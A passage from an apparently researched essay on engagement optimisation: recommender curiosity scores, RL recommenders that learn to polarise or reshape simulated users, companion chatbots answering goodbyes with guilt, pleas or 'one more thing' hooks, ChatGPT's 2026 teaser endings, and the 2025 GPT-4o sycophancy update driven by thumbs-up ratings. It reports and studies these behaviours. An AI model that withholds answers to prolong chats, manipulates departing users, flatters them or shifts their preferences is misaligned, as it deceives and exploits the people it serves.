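| Chess, gap of 3.2 | 3.92 | 0.3 | 2.74 |
| Chess, gap of 8 | 4.40 | 0.3 | 3.08 |
| Chess, gap of 12 | 4.80 | 0.3 | 3.36 |
| Another subject, gap of 3.2 | 3.92 | 0.2 | 3.14 |
| Another subject, gap of 8 | 4.40 | 0.2 | 3.52 |

If she stays with chess, Axiom 3 has the larger effect unless the next video has a gap above 9.7, about three times what she prefers. If she watches something unrelated, f for chess stays the same, and Axiom 4 has the larger effect whenever the gap is larger than τ. People who jump between subjects and take bigger steps than usual will therefore become ready for even bigger ones, while people who go deeper into one subject will want smaller and smaller steps.

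The curiosity score will usually push users towards the second pattern. Its preferred gap, τ(1 − f), is smaller than τ whenever the user has any context at all. If the system finds a video with exactly that gap and the user watches it, τ falls. (1 − f) shrinks too, so the two axioms no longer oppose each other. With the same assumptions, five chess videos in a row, each at the preferred gap, would reduce that gap from 3.2 to about 1.0. The highest possible curiosity score, which equals f, would rise from 0.2 to 0.7. According to the formula, the user would be three and a half times as curious, even though each video offered her less than a third as much new material.

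This loop differs from the one in which items raise questions and never answer them, because each chess video may be complete and instructive. The result looks more like the narrowing that the European Commission complained of on TikTok, though the viewer could equally be happily developing a hobby. Either would be an odd result for a system meant to broaden people's viewing.

Several things could stop the narrowing. The ranking also includes relevance, and users can reject what it offers. She will run out of chess videos that differ only slightly from those she has seen, and the next best may have a larger gap, which would raise τ again. In the live system, a run of cookery videos would soon remove chess from the last ten. The calculation also treats f and g as independent, but a video close to many things she has watched will often be close to her overall taste.

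The platform could easily check this by plotting the average gap and context of the videos people watched each week in both groups. The nearest published evidence comes from the 2020 variety-seeking experiment, where the increase in clicks was largest in the first week, fell slightly in the second and then held steady. This suggests that some of the initial appeal was novelty, but we can't tell from it whether people's viewing was getting wider or narrower.

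### Whether the videos were worth the curiosity

None of the three outcomes in the curiosity experiment measures user satisfaction. Users click before they can judge a video, and viewing time also rises when videos delay what users came to see, as the teasing items did in the earlier invented example. Survey participants reported how curious they felt about films, but couldn't report whether they enjoyed them because they didn't watch any.

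Completed views are the best of the three measures, and they are partial evidence that the videos satisfied people's curiosity. The share of recommended videos that people finished rose by 1.97 points, whereas many people would probably have left early if the extra clicks had come mainly from misleading titles. Someone who finishes a video about how to castle in chess has probably learned how to castle. But people also finish videos while waiting for an answer that never comes, as with the clip that ends just before the safe opens. An experiment could distinguish these cases by also recording whether each video gave viewers what they expected from its title.

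In an appendix, Li and Tuzhilin state that their axioms assume curiosity doesn't depend on how useful the missing information is. This is reasonable as psychology, because people can be curious about useless facts, such as what a film star paid for his house. But in a ranking formula, it means that a video with a useless answer can get as high a curiosity score as one with a useful answer. The relevance score may not correct for this, because it predicts clicks, and users click before they know how useful the answer is.

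The formula also assumes that watching a video closes its gap. A watched video leaves the list of candidates and counts as knowledge, whether or not it told the user anything. The first part of a two-part video could therefore withhold the ending and still raise f for the second part, just as a complete video would. If the user clicked on the second part to find out how the first one ended, the system could count the click as evidence that she responds well to curiosity and give curiosity more weight in future. The formula allows this, although the experiment doesn't show that it happened.

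Asking people is feasible even on a very large platform. In *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?* (2019), Chen, Yang and colleagues surveyed users of the shopping app Mobile Taobao. Each participant saw one recommended product and said how satisfied they were with it as a recommendation and whether they found it a pleasant surprise. They also took a short test of how curious they were in general. Among the 2,401 people who gave valid answers, those who were pleasantly surprised tended to be more satisfied, and this link was stronger for more curious people.

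This gives some support to Li and Tuzhilin's optimism, because it suggests that curious people may welcome unexpected recommendations. However, the participants were judging a product they had only just seen, so their judgements are closer to a measure of wanting it than of having found it worthwhile. Chen and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 film recommender users, which tried eight definitions of a pleasant surprise and found that none affected satisfaction.

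The 2021 experiment therefore shows that a company can increase engagement by targeting curiosity at scale, at least among younger users. It gives no evidence that satisfaction fell, and the extra completed views are modest evidence that it didn't. The company could have learned much more by asking a random sample of each group a day later whether the videos had been worth watching.

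## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

Li and Tuzhilin's recommender favoured intriguing videos because its designers had put curiosity into the score. Most platforms give no such instruction, so if their feeds keep users curious, the effect must come about in some other way. There are three possible routes:

- Selection: some items already tease, people engage with them more, and the recommender shows them more often. It can only choose among items that people have made, unlike a language model trained on user feedback, which writes its own.
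- Supply: creators notice what the recommender promotes and make more of it, as some did on YouTube when they experimented with longer videos. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, likewise describe creators moving towards formats and topics known to get high engagement.
- Planning: the recommender shows an item now because it will leave the user in a state that makes later items more engaging.

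Selection and supply require only a system that predicts the next click, and they are enough to explain the misleading thumbnails on YouTube. A recommender that also planned would change users as well as find items that suit them, even if no designer or creator intended it.

### Predicting one click and planning a session

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender will show a user two clips in turn. The first is either a complete clip of a baking contest, which the user clicks on with probability 0.6, or one that stops before the judges name the winner, which the user clicks on with probability 0.5. The second is whichever clip suits the user best by then. A user who has watched the unfinished clip will click on its sequel with probability 0.9, and any other user will click on the second clip with probability 0.3.

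| First clip | Expected clicks on the first | Expected clicks on the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Unfinished | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 1.1 |

A recommender that predicts one click at a time will start with the complete clip. If the user has already seen the unfinished one, it will exploit their curiosity by showing the sequel. But it has little incentive to create that curiosity, because the extra clicks come later and are credited to a different item.

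Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the first item credit for those later clicks. An RL system learns to maximise the total reward from a sequence of choices, so it values each item roughly as

Value = reward now + γ × (best value available next, given the user's new state)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With γ at 0, the system cares only about the current click. In the example, the unfinished clip wins once γ exceeds one third. The system doesn't need to know what a cliffhanger is, only that sessions which begin this way tend to collect more clicks.

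This doesn't necessarily make the user worse off, since the sequel may name the winner. But the calculation would be the same if the sequel also didn't name the winner, as long as people clicked on it.

### Simulated news readers

A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making better predictions or by ending up with more predictable users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system will do the second. They call an incentive hidden if the system does not act on it, and they asked whether changing the training method could reveal it.

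The first experiment was a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A program trained to maximise only its score in the current round should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training it hardly ever did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation became common, especially with large populations and frequent replacement. Each copy was still trained to maximise reward only in the current round, but copies that had cooperated earlier scored better, so selection favoured them.

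The news simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. It assumed that seeing an article on a topic always increases a user's interest in that topic, and that users become more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interests them. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would choose.

Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up the change in who used the service. A single type of user typically dominated after a few hundred steps. The simulation's rules guaranteed that users would change under ordinary training too, but population-based training made them change more. This extra change appeared only among networks that were more than 60% accurate.

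A/B tests are a little like population-based training, because they reward a version for any engagement it gained by changing its users in the first week. But companies compare far fewer versions, and much less often, and both differences made cooperation rarer in the game.

### Simulated partisans

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave an RL system a more direct opportunity to change its users. The system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. The five users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. The strongly left user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on articles from each of the other two sources.

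The key assumption was that articles from the opposing side make partisans more partisan, so a left-wing user who sees right-wing articles becomes more likely to click on left-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on studies of real social media users, but simplified it heavily.

The system learned a three-stage strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them articles from the other side, which they rarely clicked on. It then spent the second half showing them their own side's articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the same to users it wasn't trained on, but not to the centrist, whom the simulation didn't allow it to polarise.

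The sacrifice of clicks in the second quarter distinguishes this from selection, because a system that predicted one click at a time would never give them up. Showing the strongly left user eight right-wing articles would lose about 2.4 clicks, since each is 30 percentage points less likely to be clicked. To recover that loss over the last 15 recommendations, the system would have to raise the user's click rate by 16 percentage points.

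Yet the strategy earned little more reward than a simple rule that Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried. The rule recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck to whichever source had done best, and it wasn't designed to polarise users. They find it worrying that the RL system still kept learning the manipulative strategy. But the result also suggests that a company could give up manipulation without losing much, at least in a setting like this simulation.

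### Simulated users who adapt their tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who partly choose their own tastes. They drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, while trying to stay reasonably happy as judged by their current preferences. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

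They compared a recommender that considered only the next choice with one that planned ahead. They then added a penalty to the planner's objective for moving users away from their initial tastes and from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, which served as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The table shows how the items users chose score under each set of tastes.

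| Items scored by | Next choice only | Planning | Planning with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement by 31%, but its users ended up choosing things that were worth nothing by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' tastes, though less, so predicting one click at a time is only a partial safeguard.

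The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as slightly lower with the penalty, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of nearly 30% that few companies would consider slight.

A real company can't directly observe its users' tastes, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from simulated records of what users had seen and chosen, and used it to train and evaluate recommenders. The model correctly ranked the penalised planner above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised planner's combined score across the three measures at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A company relying on such a model might choose the right system and still badly underestimate how much harm the other would do.

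All three simulations assume that recommendations change users in a way the system can exploit, much as El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that their simulated user would get addicted. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The simulations are good evidence that a system can learn to exploit such changes without being told about them. They can't show how often recommendations change real users in this way, and none of them models curiosity.

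### How close deployed systems come

RL recommenders are still unusual, with YouTube as the main exception. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) says that most industrial systems optimise each recommendation separately, and De Pasquale and colleagues call RL methods largely experimental.

One of YouTube's systems uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely when high rewards have followed it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system chose which videos entered the ranking stage, and YouTube judged it on watch time. It had to learn from logs of what earlier systems had shown, which can be misleading. In a simulation that the survey describes, ten items earn rewards of 1 to 10, and the old system showed the worst items most often. A new system that doesn't correct for this will favour middling items, because they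 combine decent rewards with plenty of records. The remedy is to weight each record by the new system's probability of showing the item, divided by the old system's probability of showing it.

These weights multiply over a session. If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each of the five recommendations in a session, that session counts 32 times, so a few unusual sessions can dominate the results. This makes it hard to learn long plans from logs. Researchers are working on this problem. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), for example, applies weights of this kind across several steps.

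*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test of another YouTube recommender, which maximised each user's total engagement over a fixed number of days. The test compared it with the existing recommender, which optimised only for the immediate response. YouTube has since extended the learned ranking function of Wu and colleagues, which also uses reinforcement learning, from the suggestions beside videos to its homepage and Shorts. YouTube trains this function continuously on the past few days of users' behaviour. Its objective is satisfaction, so a plan that merely kept people watching wouldn't be enough.

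*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes FeedRec, a recommender developed with the Chinese online retailer JD.com that comes closer to the sustained-curiosity loop. Besides clicks, it rewards each scroll further down the feed and a quick return to the app. In effect, this makes step 3 of the loop part of the objective, because the system is rewarded when the user continues, whatever the reason. Scrolling had a small weight, though, and 200 scrolls counted as much as one click.

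FeedRec's reported gains are very large, but they are estimates from 17 days of old logs rather than results from a live test. It scored 4.0 clicks per visit, 25.6 items browsed and 3.9 days between visits, while the best competing results were 2.6, 18.1 and 5.7. The same method estimated that users of one competing system would return after 18.3 days on average, even though the longest gap in the data was 17 days, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

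Pinterest has live results from a system that plans without RL. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, trained its models to predict what users do later in a session as well as how they respond to the current image. An image earns credit if the user goes on to save, download or screenshot other images, with less credit for actions further away:

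Reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A model trained on this quantity has an incentive to plan ahead even though it uses ordinary prediction. However, opening another image adds no reward, so neither does an hour of searching in which the user saves nothing. Someone looking for a kitchen design probably saves images because she likes them.

Pinterest tested this and two other rewards on its home feed for several weeks each, with about 1.5% of its traffic:

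| Added to the ranking | Successful sessions | Time in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for images that users open and quickly close | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Credit for engaging with a new kind of interest | +0.10% | +0.15% |

A session counts as successful if the user takes at least one action, such as opening, saving or searching, so this is another measure of engagement, not satisfaction. Pinterest also reported that weekly users rose by about 0.1% when it rewarded later saves.

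Return visits influenced the choice of rewards but weren't a reward. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that preceded a change from rarely active to regular use. Relative to how much people had seen, deep exploration and saving were signs that they would become regular users, while skimming many topics was a sign that they wouldn't. This counts somewhat against the loop, because a company that cares about retention has reason not to treat all continued browsing as success. They also found that people returned about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions longer than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. But keen users probably have longer sessions and return sooner anyway, so this doesn't show that lengthening a session makes people return sooner.

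### Whether real recommenders do this

Kasirzadeh and Evans trace the worry about planning to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who suggested that RL recommenders might choose items partly for their long-term influence on users' interests and beliefs. A sceptic can accept that this is possible but doubt that it happens much. Changing somebody's politics is slow and uncertain, and any resulting clicks would be hard to detect among everything else that affects their behaviour. A system can also gain a lot just by matching items better to users' existing tastes, which could be enough to explain Pinterest's gains of a fraction of a percent.

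Field evidence is thin. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The later experiment in which X's ranked feed changed people's political opinions shows that a feed can change its users, but not that the ranking had learned to do so because changed users were more engaged.

The sceptic's argument is weaker for curiosity than for politics. An unfinished clip can affect what someone clicks on within a minute, and a large platform records this millions of times a day. A system that plans only two or three steps ahead could learn the pattern from those records without changing anyone's lasting preferences.

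A platform could test this by training two copies of a session-planning recommender on randomly chosen groups of users, with the same items and the same reward. One copy would learn normally. For the other, engineers would credit each item with the later behaviour of a different user who had been in a similar situation, so no item could gain credit for its own effect on what a user did next. This approximates a definition from Kasirzadeh and Evans, who say that a recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences.

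Raters who didn't know which copy had chosen an item would judge whether it answered the question it raised. If the normal copy increasingly showed more unanswered questions than the other copy did to users in similar situations, planning would be the likely cause. Selection would affect both copies, and the set of items would be fixed, so neither selection nor changes in supply would explain the difference. If the copies behaved alike, planning probably wouldn't matter much for curiosity on that platform.

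The platform would also have to ask users a few days later whether their time had been well spent, to tell good serials from endless teasing. It could then give both groups random recommendations for a week. If the groups' choices soon converged, the system had exploited passing curiosity. If they stayed different, it had probably changed people's tastes.

Only the platforms could run this experiment, but YouTube at least has much of the infrastructure it would need. Wu and colleagues describe training several experimental versions of its ranking at once on around 1% of traffic, with each version learning from the responses to its own recommendations.

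## Chatbots that end with a teaser

Unlike a video feed, a chatbot writes its own teasers. When ChatGPT explains how to cook ribs and then offers a little trick that will make them taste like a restaurant's, it has both left the trick out of its answer and written the teaser for it.

### Recommending the next question

Many chatbots finish an answer by offering to do something more. This offer is a recommendation, because the system selects one of the many questions the user might ask next. Some products recommend questions openly. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), a paper on suggesting queries to online shoppers, includes a prompt for a language model to write three follow-up options for the user to click on. If the user's intention is clear but broad, the options should narrow it down, and if it is already specific, they should suggest complementary or alternative questions. A chatbot's closing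 offer also suggests what to ask next, but with a single option, which the user accepts by typing "yes".

An offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list is harmless, because the user didn't ask for a list and many people wouldn't want one. But if a user asks how to make good ribs and the chatbot offers to share the trick that makes them good, it is offering something the user already asked for. If the trick takes one sentence, the chatbot could have written that sentence instead of the offer.

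Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask about ribs. If the answer includes the trick, 100 of them go on to ask something else, which makes 1,100 messages. If the answer ends by offering the trick, 400 say yes and the rest leave, which makes 1,400 messages. The teaser produces 27% more messages, so a company that counted messages would prefer it, even though 600 people never learned the trick.

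Withholding is also easier for a chatbot than for a publisher. A publisher needs an article to put under a teasing headline, but a chatbot can promise a trick before it has one, because it only has to produce the trick if the user says yes.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The most direct experiments on this kind of hook involve companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

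The researchers first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots, since they could simply close the app. Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app. They were more common in longer conversations, so users who say goodbye tend to be more engaged.

For the audit, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After it exchanged four pairs of messages with an app's chatbot, they sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers independently judged which replies were emotionally manipulative.

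| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish it would be 31.2%.

Most of these replies had little to do with curiosity. The most common kind complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others pleaded, demanded an answer or described physically holding the user back. Only 15.5% offered some benefit for staying, a category that De Freitas and colleagues call fear of missing out. For instance, a companion might mention a selfie it took today and ask if the user wants to see it. Replies of this kind made up 58 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, or about one in 17.

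### What a hook does to a conversation

The audit couldn't show whether the replies kept people chatting, so the researchers tested them in an experiment with 1,161 American adults in May 2025. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, then chose one of three farewells to send. Jessie answered with one of six scripted replies, chosen at random, and a prominent button for ending the conversation appeared. Participants could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid them for any extra time but didn't tell them this beforehand.

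The control reply wished the participant a calm and peaceful day. The hook was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The averages below cover everything after Jessie's reply.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent | Seconds spent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Promises one more thing | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
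| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies significantly increased all three measures. The hook had the largest effect, drawing nearly 16 times as many messages as the plain goodbye. The ratio is so high because hardly anyone replies to a plain goodbye. In absolute terms, the hook added only three or four short messages and 82 seconds.

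Messages after the hook averaged fewer than five words, compared with about ten after Jessie grabbed the user's arm. This fits people asking what the one more thing was after the hook and objecting after the arm-grabbing. For each manipulative condition, De Freitas and colleagues also read 50 conversations in which the participant had written back. After the hook, every participant showed curiosity, typically writing something like "Sure what is it?", and only 4.1% reacted negatively. In the other conditions, between 2% and 24% showed curiosity. After the arm-grabbing, about a third reacted negatively, and one participant asked whether Jessie was threatening them.

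Many people stayed in the conversation out of politeness. Across the five conditions, 42.8% of those who wrote back did so courteously, and 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave. A system that measured engagement by counting messages would have included these attempts to leave.

### Whether curiosity was the reason

After the conversation, participants rated the curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, answering three questions about each on 100-point scales. The researchers used the ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It multiplies how far the hook raised curiosity by how many more messages people sent for each extra point of curiosity.

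In the hook condition, curiosity explained part of the increase in time, messages and words. In every condition, anger explained part of the increase in messages and words but none of the extra time, perhaps because angry users sent a complaint and then left. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain any of the increases.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people in June 2025, compared only the hook and the plain goodbye, after conversations of either 5 or 15 minutes. The hook worked equally well after both lengths, so its effect didn't depend on participants getting to know Jessie first.

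| | Curiosity, plain goodbye | Curiosity, hook | Enjoyment, plain goodbye | Enjoyment, hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 50.4 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| After 15 minutes | 52.5 | 67.7 | 57.7 | 56.8 |

The hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points but did not change enjoyment. In the mediation analysis, curiosity accounted for only 0.25 to 0.30 extra messages and 6 or 7 extra seconds. The hook's total effect seems to have been about as large as in the first experiment, which found 3.4 extra messages and 82 extra seconds. If so, the curiosity ratings account for less than a tenth of the effect.

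I doubt that this means curiosity was unimportant. The analysis compares people who saw the same reply, and if nearly everyone who sees the hook asks what the one more thing is, their curiosity ratings won't predict much. People also gave these ratings only after they had finished chatting, and those who had stayed might have inferred from this that they were curious. The comparison between replies is more persuasive, because people were randomly assigned to them. The reply with a promise of information led to more than twice as many messages as any with only pleas or threats.

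The experiment lacks a condition in which Jessie says the one more thing straight away, such as "Before you go, good luck with the interview." That reply would also prolong the farewell, but it would leave nothing to ask about. Without this condition, we can't separate the effect of curiosity from that of politeness, since it is rude to leave when someone has announced that they have something to say. Even so, this experiment comes closer than any earlier case to isolating unresolved curiosity as a cause of engagement. Its hook withheld everything and had a very large effect, whereas the Upworthy tests varied how much a headline revealed and found tiny effects.

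The study is weaker evidence that engagement diverged from satisfaction. The enjoyment questions measured whether participants expected continuing to be fun, but nobody asked them afterwards whether Jessie's "one more thing" had been worth hearing. The researchers had scripted the promise, and GPT-4 presumably generated the rest without a script.

Expressions of romantic interest may also prolong conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. This is a correlation in the logs of some very heavy users, and it may arise because keener users are more likely to flirt.

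### What the hook costs the company

In June 2025, De Freitas and colleagues asked another 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app and showed them one farewell and the reply to it. Participants then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

| Reply | Would stop using the app, 0 to 100 | Would criticise it, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
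| Neutral | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Promises one more thing | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Demands an answer | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 73.8 | 67.3 |

People rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't hold it against the app. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore also the one with no measurable downside for the app. This weakens the hope that the risk of losing users will deter companies from using such hooks, at least in the short term. But participants saw the hook only once, in somebody else's conversation. Jessie's "one more thing" might go from charming to unbearable within days, and a one-off survey can't show when people would lose patience.

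De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know what causes the apps' behaviour. A company may have asked for it in its instructions to the model, or training may have produced it. On the apps with user-created characters, the person who wrote a character may have made it clingy. People also say clingy things to each other in novels and real life, so a model that has learned to imitate people could say them without any reward for keeping users. The zero for Flourish shows that the behaviour is avoidable, but not which of these causes explains it in the other apps.

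### ChatGPT in March 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, a new version of the model behind everyday ChatGPT conversations, on 3 March 2026. In the launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI said the model would reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The phrase "dead ends" appears in a passage about refusals, although with hindsight it sounds like a complaint about conversations that finish. The previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, had sometimes declined questions it could safely answer, and fewer dead ends meant more direct answers.

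The same post contains what looks like an early example. OpenAI asked both models about the biggest baseball signing of the off-season and why it mattered for the sport's longer-term outlook. GPT-5.3's answer ends by offering to explain why the off-season felt quieter than expected, "which is actually an interesting signal about MLB's next phase", though the question was more or less about that next phase. GPT-5.2's answer ends by offering to say whether the deal helps or undermines long-term competitive balance, so the habit of closing with an offer predates GPT-5.3. The newer model's offer is a little more of a tease, but one pair of answers doesn't show that this is true on average.

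Another of OpenAI's samples shows the useful kind of ending. A user wants help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. GPT-5.3 gives a basic formula and an example, then asks for the distance and the type of bow, which it needs to do the user's particular calculation.

Within two weeks, users were sharing much cruder endings. elDiarioAR's *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?*, a Spanish-language report from that month, collected several. In one, ChatGPT promised to reveal the only thing doctors never think to check. In another, it said that about 70% of installers make a mistake that leaves acoustic ceilings useless at exactly 100 Hz, but didn't say what the mistake was. Reddit users reported that ChatGPT apologised when they asked it to stop and then did it again.

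In one complaint, a user edited and resent the same message to find out what the promised trick was, and got a different trick each time. In another, a user found that the teasers in long conversations ended up promising things that had already come up. If these reports are right, the model sometimes wrote a teaser without a particular fact behind it and filled in the content when asked. The first report is not conclusive, because chatbots vary their wording at random and there may be several good tricks, but an offer of the one thing everybody misses should lead to the same answer each time.

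On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update that, according to its *Model Release Notes*, "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses". The examples included "You'll never believe…" and a promise to tell the user three things. In the note, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.3 Instant had used such phrasing and that it wanted less of it, but didn't explain where the phrasing came from or how much remained. Neither OpenAI nor elDiarioAR gave figures for how often it had appeared. The unanimity elDiarioAR found in a Reddit thread can't replace a survey, because people who open a thread about an annoyance are mostly people it annoys.

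### What users suspected

Many users connected the teasers with advertising, because OpenAI had announced that ads were coming to ChatGPT. Some thought the last line of each answer was reserved for ads. One thought OpenAI wanted better engagement figures to show advertisers. elDiarioAR presented the teasers as a decision by OpenAI and as a case of "enshittification", the writer Cory Doctorow's term for how platforms first serve their users and later exploit them. It cited no document or insider to support the link, and OpenAI didn't answer its questions.

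Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained the model to prolong conversations, and the company's stated policy is the opposite. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. By that standard, a teaser that delays the answer is a failure. OpenAI also cut the teasers after 13 days, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted the extra messages, unless it was more worried about the complaints.

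Engagement could still have had some influence, since a statement of aims doesn't describe the training signals. In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. In its 2025 account of how it launches models, it lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in A/B tests, but doesn't specify which patterns. If longer conversations counted in a version's favour, a model that teased would have had an advantage in those tests even if its training didn't reward teasing.

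OpenAI has also released versions of its models because people preferred them, even though it couldn't say exactly what had changed. It admitted this in a note on an August 2024 update to GPT-4o, and said it was still researching how to measure such differences in detail. This makes it easier to believe that teasers appeared without anyone asking for them.

### The innocent explanation

Chatbots may end with teasers simply because the people who rate answers liked helpful follow-ups. Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements of single responses. Given two equally good answers, a rater may well prefer the one that ends by offering something more, because it seems attentive, and training then makes such endings more common. A more enticing offer may seem better still, and the rater doesn't see the next turn, which could reveal that the promised trick was weak or that the answer had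 already covered it.

In this account, no one rewards conversation length or intends to withhold anything. The proxy is a rating of the answer, which is misleading because an offer's benefit is visible immediately but its drawbacks appear later. This would be an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law, since mild offers are often useful and the problem starts when training makes them more extreme.

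I find this more plausible than the advertising theory, but the evidence for it is also indirect. OpenAI could check fairly easily by adding a teaser to copies of a few thousand complete answers and seeing whether its reward signals scored the originals or the copies higher. It could then remove the key sentence from each copy, have the teaser offer it instead, and compare the scores again. If the first change raised scores and the second lowered them, raters had liked offers but not answers that withheld information. OpenAI could also look for teasers in versions of the model from before this stage of training. If they were already common, the more likely source would be clickbait in the text the model was first trained on.

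### When user ratings were the target

OpenAI has published a much fuller account of an earlier episode in which ratings made a model's behaviour worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

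OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this stage of training works. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals concern correctness or safety, and others whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

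A signal can lose influence when another signal is given more weight, even if its own weight stays the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If expected thumbs-up has half the weight of the primary signal, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 1.05 to 1.00. If the two weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.3.

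The update then did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users, although these tests should have stopped it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

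This is better evidence that a system learned an unwanted behaviour than anything in the companion apps or the teaser episode, because OpenAI, which ran the training, says so. Even then, OpenAI offers only an early assessment that each change "may have played a part". The episode involved approval rather than curiosity, but it is relevant to teasers because the proxy was users pressing a button to say they liked an answer, rather than clicks or minutes. Optimising for that still produced a model that OpenAI had to withdraw.

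After the sycophantic update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Less than a year later, the teasers still reached the public. They were a milder problem, and OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to notice some changes in tone and style only through real use. It corrected the teasers in 13 days, compared with about four for the sycophantic update.

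### Training on simulated users

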